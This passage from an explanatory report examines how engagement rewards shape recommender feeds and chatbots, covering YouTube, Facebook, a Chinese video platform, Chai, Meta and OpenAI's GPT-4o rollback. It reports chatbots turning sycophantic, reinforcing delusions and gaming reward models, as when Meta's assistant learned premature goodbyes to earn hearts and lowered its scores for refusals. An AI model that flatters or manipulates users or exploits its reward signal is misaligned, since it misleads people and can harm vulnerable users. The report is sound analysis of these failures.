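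The researchers compared 188 feeds made by the 47 people who could adjust every slider with X's ranking of the same posts. They used *Kendall's tau*, which ranges from −1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in opposite orders to 1 if they put every pair in the same order. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. X's ranking featured personal values such as pleasure and novelty much more strongly than social ones. The participants boosted values that concern the welfare of others the most.

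A tau of about zero doesn't show that X's ranking ignores what users want. A feed in random order would have about the same tau. X had already selected every post in the pool for its appeal to that user, and a reader may care more about whether a post is funny or comes from a friend than about which values it expresses. The experiments asked people to recognise their value-ranked feed, not to say whether they preferred it. In the slider experiment, with 250 participants, people picked the right feed out of two 73% of the time if they had adjusted one slider and 62% if they had adjusted more. The sliders clearly had a noticeable effect, but a single session can't show whether people would keep using such a feed or be glad they had.

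### One video in 400

The sleep-reminder campaign on a Chinese short-video platform shows how far a much smaller change can spread when the feed keeps learning. For the campaign, which Luo and colleagues studied, 28 celebrities recorded clips urging viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked the reminder clips by

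$$\text{score}=f(\text{user},\text{video},\text{context})+b$$

where $f$ is the usual score, based on predicted viewing time, likes and shares, and $b$ is a fixed bonus. The bonus ended once the user had received one reminder. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most one in 400 of a day's recommendations. Over the whole eight days, that was about one in 3,200.

Yet this produced the rises mentioned earlier, of about 2% in total use and nearly 15% in late-night use. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised late-night use by 93%, but that percentage is relative to the average user's late-night viewing. People who received a reminder were by definition up at night, so the rise relative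 to their own habits was probably smaller.

After the campaign, total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. They argue that the recommender had been in an *inaction zone*, showing some users too few celebrity videos to correct its low estimate of their interest. Reactions to the reminder supplied the missing evidence, so related videos kept appearing after the bonus ended.

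Several findings fit this explanation. The mix of recommended videos changed for weeks, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been shown. Live streams, which the altered ranking did not cover, gained no viewing time. In nearly every category, users also became more likely to watch what the feed recommended, as would be expected if the feed matched them with better videos.

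Other findings fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share for games rose by nearly 4% in both periods. If people who stay up later watch more gaming videos, the extra late-night use could have changed the mix of videos, rather than the mix causing the extra use. Luo and colleagues also predicted the largest response among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated effects follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The lasting rise in use is well supported, but the explanation is plausible rather than proven because the researchers couldn't observe the recommender's estimates directly.

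If the explanation is right, a system that learns from feedback can give a welfare measure the opposite of its intended effect. The platform showed the clip to encourage people to stop watching, but its ranking model received only the fact that they had watched it. Developers could leave reactions to such messages out of the training data, and should keep measuring after a campaign ends. An A/B test that counted only how many people watched the reminder would have made the campaign look successful.

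Small differences can also grow without any campaign. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people chose to read it by about 40%, but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found it. A system that treats clicks as evidence of interest without correcting for position will therefore tend to keep a post at the top because it was already there.

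### Separating what users learn from what they are shown

If a search page shows more adverts, people click on more of them at first, but they may also learn to ignore adverts. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure this learning.

The simpler one adds a *post-period*. One group sees the new page for several months while another sees the old page, and then both see the same page. Suppose the first group now clicks on 1.9% of adverts and the second on 2.0%. The pages are identical, so the 5% relative difference must come from what the first group experienced earlier.

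The other method gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google draws a fresh random group from users who normally see the old page and shows them the new one for that day only. Researchers compare this group with people who have had the new page for weeks. As in the first method, both groups see the same page when they are compared. This let Hohnhold and colleagues track how users' willingness to click gradually moved towards a new level as they got used to a change.

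*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that users became more willing to click on adverts after relevant ones had led them to good pages, and less willing after poor ones. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to take account of these long-term effects. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They inferred users' satisfaction from the quality of the adverts and users' later behaviour, and did not measure welfare separately.

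This is direct field evidence that a system's choices change how users later behave, although the users may have changed their expectations of adverts rather than their tastes. The method doesn't transfer easily to a personalised feed. After the sleep campaign, both groups returned to the same ranking rule, but the recommender now had different data about each group and so showed them different videos. The remaining gap in use therefore combines the effect of what users learned with the effect of the recommender's new data. Separating the two would require giving both groups a feed that ignored their histories.

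### When the first weeks mislead

Early results have also reversed on social platforms. Many of these platforms rank items by combining predicted engagement with *quality scores*, which are the same for every viewer and rate, for example, whether an item is clickbait or spam. Cunningham and colleagues collected two cases in which a platform changed how much these scores counted and waited to see the longer-term effects.

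| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from a group's ranking | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |

A two-week test would have favoured the wrong version both times. People apparently click on more clickbait when they see more of it, then gradually lose interest in the service. Most launch decisions therefore come before the benefit of quality scores appears.

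The review does not support simply dropping engagement from the ranking. When Facebook and Instagram moved people to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. The usual rankings had combined predicted engagement with quality scores that guarded against its effects, and the experiment removed both.

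Platforms can also ask a random sample of users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did so. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using these predictions to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

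Buttons and settings have a different weakness, which is that few people use them. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure reliably measures how many people want to see likes. Still, feedback from the few who press a negative button is useful. When Facebook used it to predict which posts people would dislike, the measure of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%.

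### Whether retention closes the gap

These reversals suggest rewarding retention (whether people keep coming back) instead of clicks. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, explains that companies already want retention, and rank by engagement because it raises retention. There is a good case that rewarding retention also suits users. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that returns worse results. People search more at first because they haven't found what they need, but more of them eventually leave. A reward based on searches would therefore favour the worse engine, a mistake that rewarding retention would avoid.

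The evidence from Google, Facebook and YouTube suggests the same. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with long-term retention, though the review found no clear public evidence of this. If retention and considered preferences usually go together, a company can pursue both.

Retention is hard to optimise directly because each user provides little data, the data arrive late and nobody knows which of thousands of recommendations brought a user back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) replaces retention with earlier and more frequent signals from the user's next interactions, including negative reactions, lasting interests and "rabbit holes", in which one item leads to another. This raised both engagement and retention in long A/B tests.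 But it brings back the original problem, because an hour in a rabbit hole may be absorbing research or the kind of impulsive session that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled.

Even perfect retention data can't show whether users return because they value a service. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. In the deactivation trial, people who regularly used Facebook felt slightly better without it. The sleep campaign would count as a success if judged by retention, because it brought people back at three in the morning for at least eight weeks, although its stated aim was to get them to bed.

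The right answer probably depends on how easily people can leave. Someone who gets poor search results can try another search engine in seconds, so her return is some evidence of quality. Someone whose friends all use one social network gives up much more by leaving, so she may stay even if the feed makes her evenings worse. Measuring retention corrects for content that drives people away, but not for content that keeps them using the product against their own wishes.

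The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that feeds instead serve people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Platforms could ask about these preferences directly, use surveys, or give more weight to signals that take thought or effort. Broader measures of welfare are too insensitive to guide everyday decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move well-being and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after the company's 2018 ranking change.

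A large platform could still use such measures to check its long-term holdouts, which can supply the thousands of answers needed to detect so small an effect. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the service. Otherwise, a new ranking that drove away the unhappiest users would raise average measured satisfaction even if nobody was better off.

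## Records of deployed systems: what happened when the reward changed

Companies' own records are the main evidence of how creators respond when the reward changes for everyone, because experiments on a small share of users can't show this. These records are hard to interpret, because usually no group of users keeps the old system for comparison and companies often change several things at once. Companies also choose what to publish. Leaks and lawsuits bring out other documents, but the people who leak or sue also choose which ones.

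### YouTube: from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube ranked search results and suggested videos to get views, so a video did well if people clicked on it, even if they left after a few seconds. YouTube explained that this rewarded eye-catching thumbnails over videos that people went on to watch. It switched to watch time for suggested videos in March 2012 and for search in October. The new reward counted time spent on the recommended video and on whatever the viewer watched after it.

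Cristos Goodrow, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, told Businessworld that the switch was frightening because the company was knowingly cutting its main measure of success sharply in one day. He argued that people's time is precious, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more value from the site.

YouTube reported that after it switched its emphasis from clicks to watch time, people clicked less and watched more, and total watch time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* agreed that views had fallen but said that total time had fallen too. It also reported that the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, so total time would be lower only if views had dropped by more than 14%. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, so YouTube's account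 is more credible on this point. But views started falling in January, two months before the switch, so the switch can't explain the whole decline in views.

Some creators also tried to adapt by making shorter videos, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made longer ones to add more viewing time. YouTube warned both groups that these tactics could backfire, because it was rewarding a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

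YouTube says that watch time then grew by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. In 2012, people watched about 130 million hours a day. Business Insider's unnamed source later put the figure above 500 million. The new reward probably helped, but so did smartphones, faster connections and a larger catalogue, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed. We also can't use the totals to test Goodrow's argument about value, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, watch time can double while viewers gain nothing.

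YouTube later began surveying viewers about the videos they watched. In a 2021 company post, Goodrow explained that some viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and that YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as valued watch time. A model predicts everyone else's ratings. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from a video analytics company, lists surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time, which suggests that YouTube added satisfaction to the old reward rather than replacing it. Without knowing how YouTube weights these signals, outsiders can't tell how often it ranks a video that people would rate highly above one that they would watch for longer.

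### Facebook: from relevant posts to interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would stop focusing on finding relevant content and instead encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that they would probably spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), the company also made the change because it was worried that users were commenting and posting less.

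The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Under those weights, a post with 20 likes and ten substantial comments scores 320, while one with 100 likes and two substantial comments scores 160. The higher-scoring post could be a wedding announcement or an insult.

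Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed Facebook's new ranking. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the feed was rewarding his company's most divisive work.

By 2020, Facebook had stopped using predicted spread through long chains of reshares to boost posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it meant a material loss of interactions. In September 2020, the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. According to Facebook data scientists cited by The Washington Post a year later, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before.

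Facebook replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Facebook caused polarisation, but the claim in the documents is mostly a narrower one, that the formula changed what publishers and parties posted. The Polish estimate alone is weak evidence for this, because it comes from a single team that had reason to blame the algorithm for its own tone. The removal of the angry weight is better evidence, because the company could observe what happened when it changed one part of the formula.

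None of this evidence measures users' well-being. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people did, and it found no difference after the 2018 change. The posts in a feed can become angrier without measurably affecting the average reader, and a more negative election campaign would also harm non-users.

### GPT-4o: thumbs in the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account that a chatbot company has given of a reward going wrong. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

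A modest change in weights can have this effect. In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and two points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.1 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

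The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company concluded that several of them combined may have made the model sycophantic. The thumbs signal is a likely cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate its effect.

Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The company then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

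The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly almost at once. One user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

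People who post about chatbots are not a random sample of users, and the average user may well have preferred the flattering version despite the complaints. If so, the A/B test measured approval correctly, and OpenAI withdrew the model because it judged that approval was the wrong thing to optimize for.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy, let users opt in to a trial phase and give more attention to expert testers. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. The account did not include a promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

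### Return visits as a test for launch

By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. This casts doubt on the implication of "short-term" that a longer-term measure would have caught the problem.

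Engineers had built many candidate updates and gave users the few that scored best for intelligence and safety to try. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it as the April update.

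Choosing a model by how often users return could therefore favour flattery even if no model was trained on return visits. OpenAI made several versions and kept one that brought people back, much as the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' simulations kept learners that had changed their users. As with feeds, daily returns can't show whether people came back because the service helped them.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases show that a chatbot can go along with a delusion for weeks, but they don't show how often ChatGPT causes harm, because with 800 million weekly users, many people would have a crisis while using it even if it had no effect on them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis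 or mania in their conversations, but nobody knows how many of them would have been ill anyway.

### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It had changed how it used feedback, though it didn't say how, and had added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

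But OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure to attract more users. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told the company to pause side projects such as its video generator for eight weeks and make ChatGPT more popular, partly by making better use of signals from users.

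OpenAI says GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was more than two-thirds less sycophantic, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers also found that later models were less likely to reinforce delusions. But many users missed GPT-4o. OpenAI tried to retire it that August, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and withdrew it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

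About 27% of the posts in the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed a clear emotional attachment to it, and one man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. His account suggests that a warm chatbot can help people as well as harm them. But we can't tell from the protests whether help or harm was more common, since people may also miss a model out of habit.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows how the company weighed conflicting evidence in August 2026. OpenAI tested the new model in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out harmful replies. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, which means unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies during an online test, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

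The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. As in 2025, results from real users outweighed a warning, but this time the online test measured bad replies as well as popular ones. That is an improvement, though an online test can miss a rare problem if few of its users are in crisis. The document reports scores for emotional reliance and mental health, but its table of contents has no section on sycophancy.

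ChatGPT's flattery remained an issue, and on 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model for free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan to make answers shorter and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. OpenAI did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

### Chai: rewarding the next message

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention, but the chatbot company Chai stated that engagement was its goal. Its app lets people chat with AI characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a small language model trained on novels, without user feedback. They then trained a reward model on logs of how people had reacted to earlier replies. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies, and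 the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

They tried two rewards, one for replies after which the user kept chatting and one for replies she accepted instead of pressing a button for another. They randomly assigned new users to one of these rewards, to a combination of the two or to the original chatbot, and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the change compared with the original.

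| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one whose reward lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The difference in retention between the last two rows is within the margin of error. In other tests, with more training data and better settings, conversations became up to 70% longer.

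Because Chai assigned users at random, these gains are better established than YouTube's. But Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement and ratings. They assumed that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves, which is plausible for entertainment but may not hold for someone who uses the app because she is lonely. The star ratings added little information, since 84% were already the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict that top rating made no clear difference to conversation length.

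The reward for continued chatting also treats the last replies in every conversation as failures, whether the user left because she was bored or because it was time for bed. A reply that encourages her to sleep is likely to end the conversation, so the reward model may learn to rate such replies low. Chai's measurements can't show whether this happened, because a chatbot that made it harder to leave would score well on all of them.

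Chai also planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model repeatedly on the latest conversations. Each new version would learn from users whose habits the previous version had helped to form.

### Meta: rewarding hearts

Chai's reward counted the end of a conversation against the chatbot, but the reward in Meta's experiment with heart reactions counted it in the chatbot's favour. Han and colleagues found that answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, which helps explain the premature goodbyes described earlier. Neither Chai's reward nor Meta's measured whether the conversation had helped.

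Before adding hearts to the reward, Han and colleagues checked that their reward model could predict them. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of answers that got a heart. They suggested using the score, together with other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

This check would not have detected the problem with goodbyes. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model. Even in a version trained that way, a goodbye can raise both the predicted and the actual number of hearts, so the prediction stays accurate while the answers get worse. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and then counting the word "bye".

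The reward model also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. They considered the version that gave hearts less weight a better balance and proposed rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. Under that rule, unlike with a weighted sum, a cheerful goodbye could not make up for an unhelpful answer.

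### One bad update or gradual drift

GPT-4o had begun to change before the bad update of April 2025, which OpenAI corrected within days. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had. In April, Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had been training updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. This record fits sycophancy rising gradually and then jumping, but nobody has published sycophancy scores for each version that would confirm it.

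The rollback reversed the sudden increase in sycophancy but not the gradual increase that came before it. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, one of the versions Altman had criticised. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

A company can miss a drift like this if it compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a launch rule blocks any update that raises the share of flattering answers by more than five percentage points, and five updates in a row each raise it by three. All five pass, and the share ends up 15 points higher. A company that measures flattery would catch the rise by the second update if it compared every new model with the same earlier model.

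Facebook deliberately changed its ranking formula in 2018, and publishers and political parties gradually learned what the new one rewarded. A short test before the launch could have measured how readers reacted to existing posts, but not how parties would write their posts the following year. YouTube also switched to watch time on a known date, and the company expected the drop in views. The public figures don't measure viewers' welfare, so they can't show whether it gradually declined afterwards.

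The Chai and Meta tests compared fixed versions of a chatbot over a limited period. They show how each reward affected users' behaviour during that period, but not what would happen after several rounds of retraining on users' reactions.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The companies are appealing. Such lawsuits focus on design because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

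Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent and whether their negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. In a California civil case, each point need only be more likely than not, and nine of twelve jurors can decide. The verdict carries more weight than an accusation because both sides could present evidence and question witnesses, but it doesn't estimate how many other users the platforms harmed, or how badly.

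The case also does not isolate the effect of a learning algorithm, because it concerned whole products, which combine recommendations with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A feed that listed posts by date could have those features too. To find out how much the algorithm contributed, researchers would have to change the ranking and leave the other features alone, as the re-ranking experiments did. Conversely, a learning algorithm could harm people without anyone being negligent, if its designers could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.

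The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation trial. Most people might feel almost the same without Instagram while a few are much worse off for using it. A court considers one of those few, whose harm may not be visible in a study that reports only an average.

Cases against chatbot companies could deal more directly with how a system learns. In early 2026, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily sycophantic to keep people, including children, on the platform for longer. These are still allegations, and to test them a court would need to examine what OpenAI rewarded in training, which versions it rejected, and what its staff knew about the effect on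 users.
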